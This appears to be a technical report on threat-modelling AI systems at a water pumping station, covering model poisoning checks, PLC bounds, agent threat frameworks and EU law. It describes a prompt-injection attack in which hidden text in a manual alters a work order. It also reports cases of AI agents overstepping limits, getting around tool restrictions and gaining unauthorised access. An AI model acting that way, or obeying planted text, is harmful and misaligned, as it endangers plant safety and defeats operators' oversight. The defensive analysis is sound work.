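The historian's monthly export carries readings from the lowest levels of the plant to the vendor's cloud, and this outbound conduit mainly needs confidentiality. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out, so that the AI system has no standing access to the control network. The returning model needs stricter checks because it moves from a cloud that the utility does not control into the site network. A computer in the buffer network can collect the file and hold it while staff carry out five checks:

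1. Verify the vendor's signature, which confirms who released the file and that nobody has changed it since.
2. Open the file on an isolated computer, and accept only a format that holds parameters and no executable code. Vakhnovskyi warns that some common formats can run code when a program loads them.
3. Compare the vendor's list of training records with the station's own signed copy. All six failures should appear, with the correct dates.
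4. Run the model on past failures and on a fixed set of altered readings, and compare the results with those of the current model.
5. Run both models side by side for a week before a named person approves the change, and keep the old file in case the new one has to come out.

The signature is the easiest check to automate, but also the easiest to overrate, because if the vendor trained on poisoned records, even a conduit at security level 4 will deliver the poisoned model intact. The week of parallel running gives 504 pairs of hourly estimates for the three pumps, which can reveal new false alarms. But with six failures in ten years, there is only about a 1% chance that a pump will fail during that week, so missed failures will probably show up only in the replay of old ones. A backdoor with an unusual trigger could pass all five checks, so the plant still needs protection that does not depend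 on the model.

### Bounds, intervention points and fallback

CISA's guidance, which is voluntary, includes a table of risks that AI brings to a plant. Four of them affect the station's prediction service directly:

| Risk | Effect described by CISA | Possible response at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Less safety and availability | Retest the model after any change of equipment |
| False alarms | Distraction, human error and unnecessary downtime | Check that two other pumps are available before stopping one |
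| Dependency | Staff miss what the model misses and lose manual skills | Keep inspecting pumps that the model rates as healthy |
| Lack of explainability | Longer recovery and harder troubleshooting | Log the readings, the estimate and the model version together |

CISA is firmer about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The station's assistant may draft a work order, but it should not decide whether a pump can stay in service.

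Safe operating bounds limit the harm a wrong output can do. Suppose the utility lets a model write pressure set points. The PLC could keep them between 3 and 6 bar and change them by at most 0.1 bar per minute. A malicious jump from 4 to 9 bar would then become a 20-minute climb to 6 bar, giving an operator time to notice. The limits have to be set in the PLC, where neither the model nor its vendor can alter them. Vakhnovskyi also recommends limiting how fast a neural network can adjust a controller and enforcing that limit outside the network.

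A compromised model can cause harm while keeping every value within its bounds. Vakhnovskyi describes a possible attack in which every watering and lighting value is acceptable but the combination damages the crop. A pump that switches constantly between two permitted speeds could wear out early, so the PLC should also limit the number of speed changes per hour.

CISA suggests requiring a person to intervene at points triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change of state. The station could require approval for any set point change above 0.5 bar, or whenever fewer than three pumps are available. The approval screen should show the raw readings, because a reviewer who sees only the model's recommendation has little basis for questioning it.

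The guidance also advises operators to define when the plant will revert to conventional automation or manual control. For the prediction service, the trigger could be a handheld measurement that contradicts the historian, or three hours without an estimate. The team would then rely on the fixed vibration alarm and inspect every pump weekly. Vakhnovskyi advises that during an attack, staff should cut the outside connections, keep the local control loops running and take readings with handheld instruments, rather than shut down the control system to isolate it.

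### When people are too slow or out of practice

Human review works only if the reviewer has time to act before the harm occurs. The prediction service forecasts 14 days ahead, so a technician has time to check an alert. In Vakhnovskyi's greenhouses, the time available varies much more. High humidity causes disease in 48 to 72 hours, but plants whose roots hang in mist start to fail within minutes of losing irrigation.

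Water mains can be faster still. A sudden change Δ*v* in the speed of the water changes the pressure by about

Δ*p* = *ρa*Δ*v*,

where *ρ* is the density of water and *a* is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe. For a change of 1 metre per second and a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, this is 1 million pascals, or 10 bar. In a main 1 kilometre long, the wave reaches the far end and returns in about two seconds. No approval screen can help at that speed, so a model with direct control of pumps or valves needs automatic limits and a physical surge valve. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that unsafe timing and duration may be especially hard to correct when AI acts faster than its human controllers.

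The hydrogen system falls in between. Flehmig and colleagues' model monitors a leak for ten seconds and then produces forecasts within seconds, which leaves operators minutes to respond. But the full system's average error was about 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen, which is large compared with the 4% limit. The researchers advise operators to act cautiously when a forecast is uncertain and to trigger a safety barrier instead of waiting. That advice is sound where stopping is safe, but at the pumping station, stopping a second pump at peak demand is itself a hazard, so the procedure has to specify which action is the cautious one.

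Relying on the model can also slowly erode technicians' skill at spotting failures. The station's technicians see a failing pump only about once every 20 months. If the model catches 90% of them, the technicians have to notice one unaided only about once every 17 years, and few people stay good at a task they perform that rarely. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including handheld vibration and temperature readings and their own senses.

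The station could have a technician rate each pump every month before seeing the model's estimate. Disagreements between the two would reveal sensor faults, drift and possibly tampering, and the ratings would give the vendor labels that do not depend on the model. The monthly rating would also keep at least one person able to recognise a worn bearing by its sound.

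## How should language-model assistants and agents in a plant be modelled?

The language-model assistant at the pumping station drafts the written orders that even experienced technicians work from. The station's data flow diagram shows the assistant as a single process, which hides most of what can go wrong with software that reads documents written by outsiders and, in some plants, acts on them.

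### From answering questions to taking actions

A language model in a plant may answer a technician's question about a fault code, draft a work order, write code for a PLC or operate other software. A person can read the answer, draft or code before anything happens. When the model operates other software, it is working as an agent, and a wrong output may close a work order or change a set point before anyone sees it.

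Language models and agents usually run at Levels 4 and 5, far from the machinery, but the level is a poor guide to how much harm they can do. A work order that a model drafts at Level 4, for example, determines which pump a technician switches off at Level 0.

Controller code is unusual because an engineer can test it before use. Joint guidance from CISA and its Australian partner agency, ASD's ACSC, suggests starting on test infrastructure, with virtualised controllers where physical effects don't matter, and later moving to real hardware outside production. But an undetected error may stay in the PLC for years. The threat model should therefore show the code's whole route, from the request through testing and approval to the controller.

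### How a sentence in a manual alters a work order

Suppose the failure estimate for pump 2 rises above 0.8. The assistant receives the estimate, looks up the bearing procedure in the supplier's manual and drafts a work order. Someone has added an instruction to the manual, in white text on a white page, for any AI system to put pump 3 on the order. A technician reading the manual can't see the instruction, but the text-extraction software passes it to the model. The draft is correct except for the pump number. The team takes a healthy pump out of service, pump 2 runs until its bearing seizes, and the station has one working pump when it needs two at peak demand.

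This is prompt injection. It works because the model receives everything as one sequence of text:

input = standing instructions + user's request + manual + failure estimate

A language model's output can depend on any part of its input sequence. Developers can mark where a manual begins and ends in that sequence, but training only makes the model more likely to follow the markers. Databases offer stronger protection: if a programmer sends a command separately from its data, a name typed into a form never runs as a command. A PLC has a similar protection, since a pressure reading cannot rewrite its control program.

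Manuals are especially hard to filter because they consist largely of instructions. The assistant is supposed to copy "tighten the bolts to 60 newton metres" into the work order, so a filter cannot delete every command. It has to separate instructions meant for a technician from those meant for the assistant, and an attacker can word the second kind to look like the first.

STRIDE-AI (2026) showed in a chatbot test that filters help, but 15% of the attacks still succeeded, so filters would be a weak sole defence. If an attacker could try 12 wordings, each with an independent 15% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 86% of the time (1 − 0.85¹²). The attempts would not be fully independent, and someone might notice the early failures, but an attacker with access to the same language model could rehearse elsewhere and send only the wording that worked.

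More capable agents still have this problem. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that began with a request to summarise a web page. The agent was set to choose and run tools without asking. TNW says each step was defensible by itself but "nobody approved the chain". A plant agent that reads supplier documents and can call other software has the same weakness, even if its tools are different.

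### Drawing the assistant so that the attack shows

In the station's original diagram, the manual reaches the assistant through flow 10, which crosses a trust boundary. An analyst would ask whether someone could tamper with the text on the way, and could conclude that no one can, because the manufacturer is allowed to write its own manuals and the file may carry a valid signature. The assistant then sends the altered order to the maintenance team through flow 11. That flow crosses no trust boundary, so STRIDE per interaction does not cover it.

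STRIDE per element works a little better because the analyst considers elevation of privilege for every process. An experienced analyst might realise that the manual's author has gained the power to write work orders, but would get no help from the diagram, which labels the arrow "text of manuals" and omits the assistant's tools.

The remedy is to draw the parts separately. Slides by Sotiropoulos, which NIST hosts, show an autonomous agent as a language model with planning, memory and tools. For a threat model, it is also worth drawing the checks between the model and its tools:

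| Part | How to draw it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Process, with a trust boundary between its output and everything else | Every source of text that can reach it |
| Memory | Data store | Who or what can add an entry, and when entries expire |
| Tools | One process for each set of permissions | The actions each tool allows and the account it uses |
| Permission check | Process between the model and the tools | The rules, and who can change them |
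| Approval step | External entity, such as the maintenance planner | What the planner sees, and what the software blocks until the planner agrees |

The analyst then traces each outside text to every tool it could influence. If the assistant can draft orders, close them and buy parts while a manual is in its input, whoever wrote the manual may be able to do all three through the assistant. The trace shows this problem even when every login and signature is valid.

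It also suggests a better defence than a filter. Ordinary code can copy the pump number from the prediction service's record straight into the order, so that the model writes only the description of the work. The hidden line then cannot change that field, although it could still put "pump 3" in the description. Software can reject a draft in which the field and the description disagree, and can check bolt torque and part numbers against a list that an engineer has approved.

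Memory needs its own entry in the diagram because it can prolong an attack. If the assistant saves an incorrect note from a supplier's manual, such as "use pump 3 for bearing work", later drafts may repeat the error even after the supplier corrects the manual. If the team records the source of each note, it can delete every note that came from a bad document.

### Threat lists made for agents

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) puts these threats into a seventh STRIDE category, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents. The category covers prompt injection, context poisoning (corrupting the material or memory the model works from), unsafe tool invocation and reasoning subversion. The paper's diagrams also include memory stores and tool modules, which is probably as valuable as the new category, because an analyst who sees a tool in a diagram is likely to ask who can make the agent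 use it.

The evidence for ASTRIDE's seventh category is thin. ASTRIDE is also an automated tool, in which several image-reading models examine a diagram and a separate language model combines their findings. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 synthetic records. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before training, but also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use afterwards. This shows that a model trained on labelled examples of these threats can name more of them, but not that people find more threats with the seventh category than with ordinary STRIDE. Bandara and colleagues report no precision or recall, and they acknowledge signs of overfitting, where a model does better on its training examples than on new ones.

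MAESTRO divides an agent system into layers instead of adding a letter. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced it through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The last column below applies each layer to the station:

| Layer | What it covers | Example at the station |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents in use, and the people and applications they serve | Someone impersonates the vendor's maintenance agent |
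| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all layers, including AI security tools | An intruder misleads an agent that reviews access logs |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | An intruder deletes the log of the assistant's tool calls |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Cloud or on-site computers | An intruder reaches the assistant from another server |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A library update contains malicious code |
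| 2. Data operations | Databases and document retrieval | Someone adds a false manual to the library |
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying language model | A flood of requests delays urgent work orders |

Huang argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover data poisoning and struggles with autonomous behaviour. The first claim is too strong, since poisoned repair records fit under tampering. The second is fairer, because STRIDE does not prompt analysts to consider two agents that collude, or an agent whose goal has drifted from its owner's. Layer 5 is also useful because the station's diagram omits monitoring, although STRIDE covers deletion of the log well enough once the log is added to the diagram.

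The seven-layer version of MAESTRO is long, with 38 threats in layers 3 to 7 alone. A three-pump station can ignore some of these, such as manipulated agent marketplaces and pricing. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open review. It has ten layers and describes compromised agents as "embedded insider threats operating at machine speed". The Alliance's companion paper, *AI Agents* (2026), assigns layers 1 to 3 to infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 to agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 to governance and accountability.

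Support for MAESTRO comes mostly from worked examples. Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* applies it to a booking system, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* to messages between agents, and Leath and Huang's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (2026) to the pipeline that developers use to test and release software. These examples show that analysts can use MAESTRO's layers to find threats, but they are weak evidence that the same analysts would have missed those threats with STRIDE and a better diagram.

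OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has the shortest list. It announced its top ten for agents at a security conference in December 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives short definitions. The station examples and the STRIDE column below are a judgement, not OWASP's:

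| OWASP threat | Example at the station | Nearest STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Hidden text changes the assistant's task | Elevation of privilege, partly |
| Tool misuse | The assistant closes a valid order with a tool it may use | None |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The assistant uses a planner's account and inherits every right | Elevation of privilege |
| Supply chain | A plug-in for reading manuals is malicious | Tampering |
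| Unexpected code execution | The assistant runs a script from a document | Elevation of privilege |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note affects later drafts | Tampering |
| Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges a message from the vendor's agent | Spoofing |
| Cascading failures | A false alert leads to a work order, a parts order and a wrong repair record | None |
| Exploiting human trust | A technician follows a fluent but wrong order | None |
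| Rogue agents | The assistant bypasses a limit without any attacker | None |

Most of the threats on the list fit reasonably well into STRIDE's categories. STRIDE misses four threats, which involve permitted actions, human trust or errors that spread. It missed the slowed pump for a similar reason, because the operator needed no new rights. A plant's safety engineers would probably recognise the four threats more easily than the others on the list.

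OWASP also has a longer list of 15 agent threats, which *Agent Security* (securedgenai) groups by type. One of them, overwhelming the human in the loop, matters a good deal for approval steps. *Threat Taxonomy*, a community playbook, extends the 15 to 47 and sorts the additions by MAESTRO layer. Neither list covers how often the threats occur. For the station, it is enough to use the top ten as a set of extra questions about the redrawn assistant.

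### When the agent itself is the source of harm

The rogue-agent entry comes last in the list but deserves more attention, because recent cases show agents overstepping without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal.

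The link-shortening cases are the most instructive for a plant because the model found a permitted route around a tool's limit. A maintenance agent that cannot open a pump's record directly might reach it through a reporting service that nobody thought to restrict. The threat model should treat each limit as something the agent may try to get around to finish its task.

Written prohibitions are also a weak control. While carrying out example tasks on random web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and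 reporting it "unacceptable". A software-enforced list of permitted actions would have covered this case without anyone having to foresee it. Someone would also need to read the agent's log well before two months had passed.

Tests give some idea of how often agents overstep, although none of those below involved industrial control:

- In a hacking exercise run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards.
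- In a simulated gym booking system, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a weak software interface in 9 of 10 tests, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026).
- Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

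These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The first two come from situations that gave the agent both a goal and a way to overstep. In the large search, an initial scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, as showing signs of internet access. Plant operators shouldn't copy any of these rates into their risk calculations. They should estimate how often their own agent will meet an obstacle and have a way around it, and then remove as many of those workarounds as they can.

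The gym test suggests checking where the station's maintenance software enforces the planner's approval. If it does so only in the user interface, an agent that connects directly to the software may be able to skip the approval. The server has to refuse any unapproved order, whoever sends it.

The four access cases suggest another risk, which is that a test environment may be connected to live systems by mistake. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and connected it to the real internet. A utility could make the same mistake by testing an agent against what its engineers believe is a spare historian. Actions that are harmless in a simulator could then reach live equipment, so engineers should block the network route from the test computer to the plant instead of relying on the agent's instructions.

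### Safety decisions and bounded permissions

CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and language models can fabricate plausible but false information. The phrase "almost certainly" leaves a little room for exceptions.

Testing is unlikely to provide the missing confidence. Suppose an assistant handles 50 work orders a week, and the utility will accept one dangerous error in ten years, or about one in 26,000 orders. If a test produces no errors in *n* independent trials, the error rate is probably below 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so the utility would need about 78,000 clean trials. It would also have to test each new version of the model. The trials would still be weak evidence of how often the assistant makes dangerous errors when an attacker chooses the text.

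Deciding whether a pump can stay in service is clearly a safety decision. Filling in a work order can also be one, though less obviously, because the wrong pump number can leave the town short of water and a missing step to isolate the motor can injure a technician. The station's engineers could assess what harm a wrong value in each field could do. Ordinary code or a person should supply any field where an error could hurt someone.

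There is nevertheless a good case for letting agents do more than draft text. Requiring a person to approve everything can produce very little oversight. If one draft in 500 is wrong and a planner approves 50 a week, the planner sees a wrong one about every ten weeks and may well have stopped reading closely by then. A limit enforced by software does not depend on anyone's attention. It also protects against prompt injection, hallucination and a rogue agent, because it restricts the action regardless of the cause.

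CISA's guidance leaves some room for this, because its intervention points are meant for plants where AI already updates control logic. It also wants the AI's identity in the logs to be distinct from those of users and other machines. At the station, an agent could have its own account with these permissions:

- It can read copies of historian data that the plant pushes out, but has no standing connection into the control network.
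- It can request an extra inspection without approval, up to five a week.
- It can draft an order to take a pump out of service, but only the planner can issue it.
- It cannot change set points, alarm thresholds, repair records or its own permissions.

The inspection request is a sensible place to start because a mistake wastes some of a technician's time but doesn't affect the pumps, unless the inspection requires a shutdown. The weekly cap matters too, since hundreds of needless requests would keep the team from necessary work.

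Actions that are each permitted can be dangerous in combination, so checking them one at a time is not enough. For example, two orders, each reasonable, could take pumps 2 and 3 out of service on the same afternoon. The software should therefore check the state that an action would produce, and reject any order that would leave fewer than two pumps available at peak demand. The same rule should apply to orders from people, since a tired planner could make the same mistake.

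## What do standards and laws require of a plant's threat model?

Three European Union laws require the makers of software, AI systems and machines to assess and reduce risks, including the risk of attack. Most of these duties fall on the maker of a product, not on the plant that uses it. None of the laws prescribes a threat modelling method such as STRIDE, attack trees or PASTA. Technical standards describe in more detail what a threat model should contain, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

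Suppose the pumping station is in the EU. The laws apply to products sold there, wherever the vendor is based. The dates below reflect *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed parts of the AI Act in July.

| Rule | Main duty falls on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Manufacturer | 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | 20 January 2027 |
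| AI Act: high-risk uses, including water supply | Provider, with some duties for the operator | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: risk assessment and security requirements | Manufacturer | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in other regulated products | Provider | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements for machinery | Manufacturer | By 2 August 2028 |

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the vendor

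The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include software such as the station's prediction service. From December 2027, the vendor must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. The assessment must consider the intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable use, the conditions of use (such as the operating environment or the assets to protect) and how long customers will use the product. The vendor must document the assessment and keep it up to date during the support period, which is normally at least five years.

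This is close to a threat model, although the Act doesn't call it one. The Act defines risk as a combination of the size of a loss and its likelihood, as PASTA's last stage does. A vendor could use any of the methods described so far, as long as the result shows which of the Act's security requirements apply and how the product meets them.

Some of those requirements suit a learned component well. The product must protect data against changes the user has not authorised, and must log access to data and changes to it. Both requirements would help against an intruder who deletes failure records.

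The Act also bars manufacturers from selling a product with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". This does not necessarily rule out neural networks, most of which are known to be vulnerable to evasion, because the Act counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The vendor therefore has to show, as a good threat model would, which sensors an attacker could realistically control and how far the attacker would have to shift the readings.

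The reporting duties already apply, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). If the vendor discovers that an intruder has altered training records in its cloud, and this counts as a severe incident, it must send an early warning to the national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The vendor must also inform affected customers, but the Act sets no deadline in hours. A utility that installs a new model every month should put a deadline in its contract with the vendor.

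The reporting duties cover products already on the market. The other requirements apply to a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if the vendor later makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the intended purpose. Routine monthly retraining probably does neither, so a prediction service the station bought in 2026 could remain exempt from those requirements for years.

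### When does the AI Act treat a model as high-risk?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Providers of systems that continue to learn in use must also address feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The station's retraining loop has this problem when a timely repair leads to worrying readings being labelled "healthy", although it is unclear whether a model that the vendor retrains offline "continues to learn" in the legal sense.

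Article 15 applies only if the model is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, and its recitals give systems for monitoring water pressure as an example. A failure-prediction model is a borderline case. The European Union's July amendments exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, user assistance and quality control. But they also state that a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

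Both of the station's learned components could fall on either side of this line. The vendor may market the prediction model as a way to plan maintenance, but a missed failure could contribute to a dry main. The assistant may seem to be only user assistance, but an error in a work order could injure a technician. The barrier analysis in the section on physical harm is useful evidence. If inspections, a fixed alarm and a standby pump would all catch the model's mistake, the vendor can argue more strongly that the model's failure endangers no one. The argument weakens if the utility stops inspecting pumps that the model rates as healthy. Since the vendor normally classifies the system but the utility maintains the barriers, the vendor should state in its instructions which barriers it assumes.

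The utility can also take on the provider's duties by changing how it uses a system. If the utility lets a maintenance-planning model decide whether a pump may stay in service, it may turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one and become its provider. The original vendor must then normally supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But under the amended Article 25, the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not change the system into a high-risk one. The utility's engineers should check for that restriction before they expand the model's role.

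A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, if its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. An assessment that covers stolen passwords but not poisoning would therefore not be enough. The vendor must still show accuracy and robustness separately, and six recorded failures are very little evidence for either.

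Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the high-risk rules partly exempt older systems. They apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 only after its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could matter to a town-owned utility.

### Machinery, corruption and self-evolving behaviour

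The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will have no transitional phase in which they can choose between the two, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers.

The new rules on "protection against corruption" cover accidental or deliberate interference with a machine's software, data and connections. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes them as requiring that connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The rules set this outcome but let the manufacturer choose how to find the threats to it. If a pump's controller accepts set points from a model, the manufacturer would have to consider a compromised model as well as a compromised laptop.

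The Regulation also covers control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. A safety component that uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour also needs assessment by an independent body. The station's prediction service is not such a component, because a conventional temperature trip protects the pump, but a learned replacement for that trip might be one. IBF Solutions reports that industry groups found the meaning of these provisions unclear. One open question is whether a model counts as self-evolving if its parameters change only when the vendor releases a new version.

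Manufacturers tried to delay some of these rules. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions until the Cyber Resilience Act applies in December 2027, because the relevant standards were not due until late 2026. IBF Solutions reports that the industry estimates compliance costs at more than €1 million per platform architecture. An earlier version of the request also sought to delay the AI provisions by at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed that version in November 2025, arguing that the dangers of remote access were already familiar and that companies which had not prepared would not do so with more time. The industry dropped the request to delay the AI provisions from its revised paper in March. The Digital Omnibus amended the Machinery Regulation in July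 without postponing either set of rules, and in August EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

The Omnibus changed which law governs high-risk AI in machines. Most of the AI Act's requirements will no longer apply directly to such AI. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that this change was contentious and came at short notice.

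*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, by two trade union officials (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), argues that moving the AI Act's rules for machinery to another law leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. It describes a forklift whose AI-supported brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. The concern is reasonable, but the move is not the main cause of the wait, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for other regulated products to August 2028. The larger risk is that the Commission finishes late or writes weaker requirements. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements will apply from January, and manufacturers may use AI Act standards to show that they meet the AI-related requirements.

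### What the standards ask for

IEC 62443-4-1, the part of the industrial security series that covers product development, has the most detailed requirement for a threat model. It applies to the supplier. The 2018 edition requires every product to have a threat model that covers:

- data flows, trust boundaries, processes, data stores and external entities
- communication protocols and physical ports
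- possible attacks, and the severity of each threat on a scale such as CVSS
- the response to each threat
- dependencies on outside code

The supplier must review the threat model at least once a year after release, even if the design has not changed.

The standard does not name a method, but this list largely describes an annotated data flow diagram. STRIDE fits it well, while an attack tree alone would not be enough. The list suits learned components less well. A data store can represent the training data, but the list of dependencies covers code, so a supplier could complete it without considering a pre-trained model. CVSS has no obvious score for two deleted failure records. A yearly review would also miss up to eleven retrained versions, so the vendor should at least check after each retraining whether the data sources, labels or access rights have changed.

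ETSI, a European standards body, addresses AI directly in TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The 2025 specification grew out of a British government code of practice. It asks both developers and system operators to analyse threats, and advises that threat modelling cover attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference. Developers must also tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, so that operators can include them in their own threat models, which would be valuable at the pumping station. ETSI later turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which requires threat modelling but does not prescribe a method. A European Standard is still voluntary, and it creates a legal presumption of conformity with an EU law only if the Commission cites it for that purpose in the Official Journal.

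ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats and failures in AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025, so a buyer should check its current status before naming it in a contract. It can help a team recognise attacks, but because it is guidance, it sets no requirements against which a vendor could prove compliance.

CISA and its partner agencies recommend that operators consult three ETSI documents, including TS 104 223, but warn that international AI standards are "broadly aligned" to IT environments. A vendor may therefore be able to meet an AI security standard without showing that its product responds fast enough for a control loop, or that the plant stays safe when the model is wrong. IEC 62443 was written for industrial equipment but without training data in mind, so a plant needs to draw on both IEC 62443 and AI security standards.

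The same guidance advises security teams to add techniques from MITRE ATLAS when they model threats and to update their threat models regularly with attacks such as poisoning. Its example pairs ATLAS with the ATT&CK matrix for office and cloud networks. A plant should also include ATT&CK's separate matrix for industrial control systems, because the analysis could otherwise stop before it reaches the PLC. All of this advice is voluntary.

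### Who owes which document at the pumping station

The operator's main cybersecurity duties come from a fourth EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which member states implement through national legislation. It requires organisations in sectors such as drinking water to analyse risks, take proportionate security measures, consider their suppliers and report significant incidents. It generally applies to medium-sized and larger organisations, so a very small utility may not be covered.

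| Document | Who produces it | Can the utility insist on seeing the vendor's documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk assessment of the prediction service | Vendor | No; authorities can request it |
| List of software components | Vendor | No; the vendor may choose to share it |
| Instructions, including known circumstances that could create significant cyber risks | Vendor | Yes |
| Declaration of conformity | Vendor | Yes, in full or simplified form |
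| If high-risk: stated accuracy and instructions for human oversight | Vendor | Yes |
| Risk analysis of the plant's networks and suppliers | Utility, if NIS2 applies | Not applicable |
| If high-risk: logs and a named person to oversee the system | Utility | Not applicable |

The vendor's first four documents become compulsory in December 2027 if the product falls under the new rules. The AI Act already requires both companies to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, whatever the model's risk class. The July amendments clarify that the companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

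The contract matters because, as the table shows, the utility's engineers have no right to see the vendor's risk assessment, the document that would help them most. CISA advises operators to negotiate for details of AI features, a list of software components, information about where models run, and limits on how the vendor uses plant data. It also wants vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. That goes further than the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules, because a model can give dangerous advice without an attack or a security flaw.

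The utility should ask for three more items for its retraining loop: a summary of the threats the vendor has not resolved, a list of the failure records used to build each model, and the results of the vendor's tests with altered readings. Without them, the two companies can easily overlook who is responsible for the repair records. The vendor can treat those records as the customer's data, and the utility can treat training as the vendor's business. Both could produce every document in the table without asking who can change a label.

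## How well do these methods work when people or AI tools use them?

A good threat modelling method should prompt someone at the utility or its vendor to ask who can change a label. Few researchers have tested how often methods do this, and most of their studies are small.

### Counting what an analyst finds and misses

Suppose a panel of experts has agreed on a list of 40 threats to the pumping station. An analyst who has not seen the list spends six hours on the 93 STRIDE questions and reports 25 threats. Of these, 18 are on the list and the other 7 could not happen.

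| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of reported threats that are real | 18/25 | 72% |
| False threats | 7/25 | 28% |
| Recall: share of real threats that the analyst reported | 18/40 | 45% |
| Missed threats | 22/40 | 55% |
| Productivity | 18/6 | 3 real threats per hour |

An analyst can usually improve recall by reporting every threat they can imagine, or precision by reporting only the obvious ones. Whether it is worse to waste meeting time on false threats or to risk losing a pump to a missed one depends on the plant. None of these measures weights threats by importance, so overlooking the deleted failure records counts the same as overlooking a minor leak of pump statistics.

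Agreement between analysts should be measured separately. Suppose a second analyst finds 16 real threats, 8 of which the first analyst also found. Together they have found 26 threats, but they agree on only 31% of them. Low agreement means the result depends heavily on who did the work. A utility would then struggle to tell whether this year's threat model differs from last year's because the plant changed or because a different analyst did the work.

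### Why nobody knows what is missing

A real plant has no complete list of threats, so studies can count the threats that people find much more easily than the ones they miss.

The overlap between two analysts gives a rough estimate of the total. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ real threats, with *m* in common, the total is about

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m* = (18 × 16)/8 = 36.

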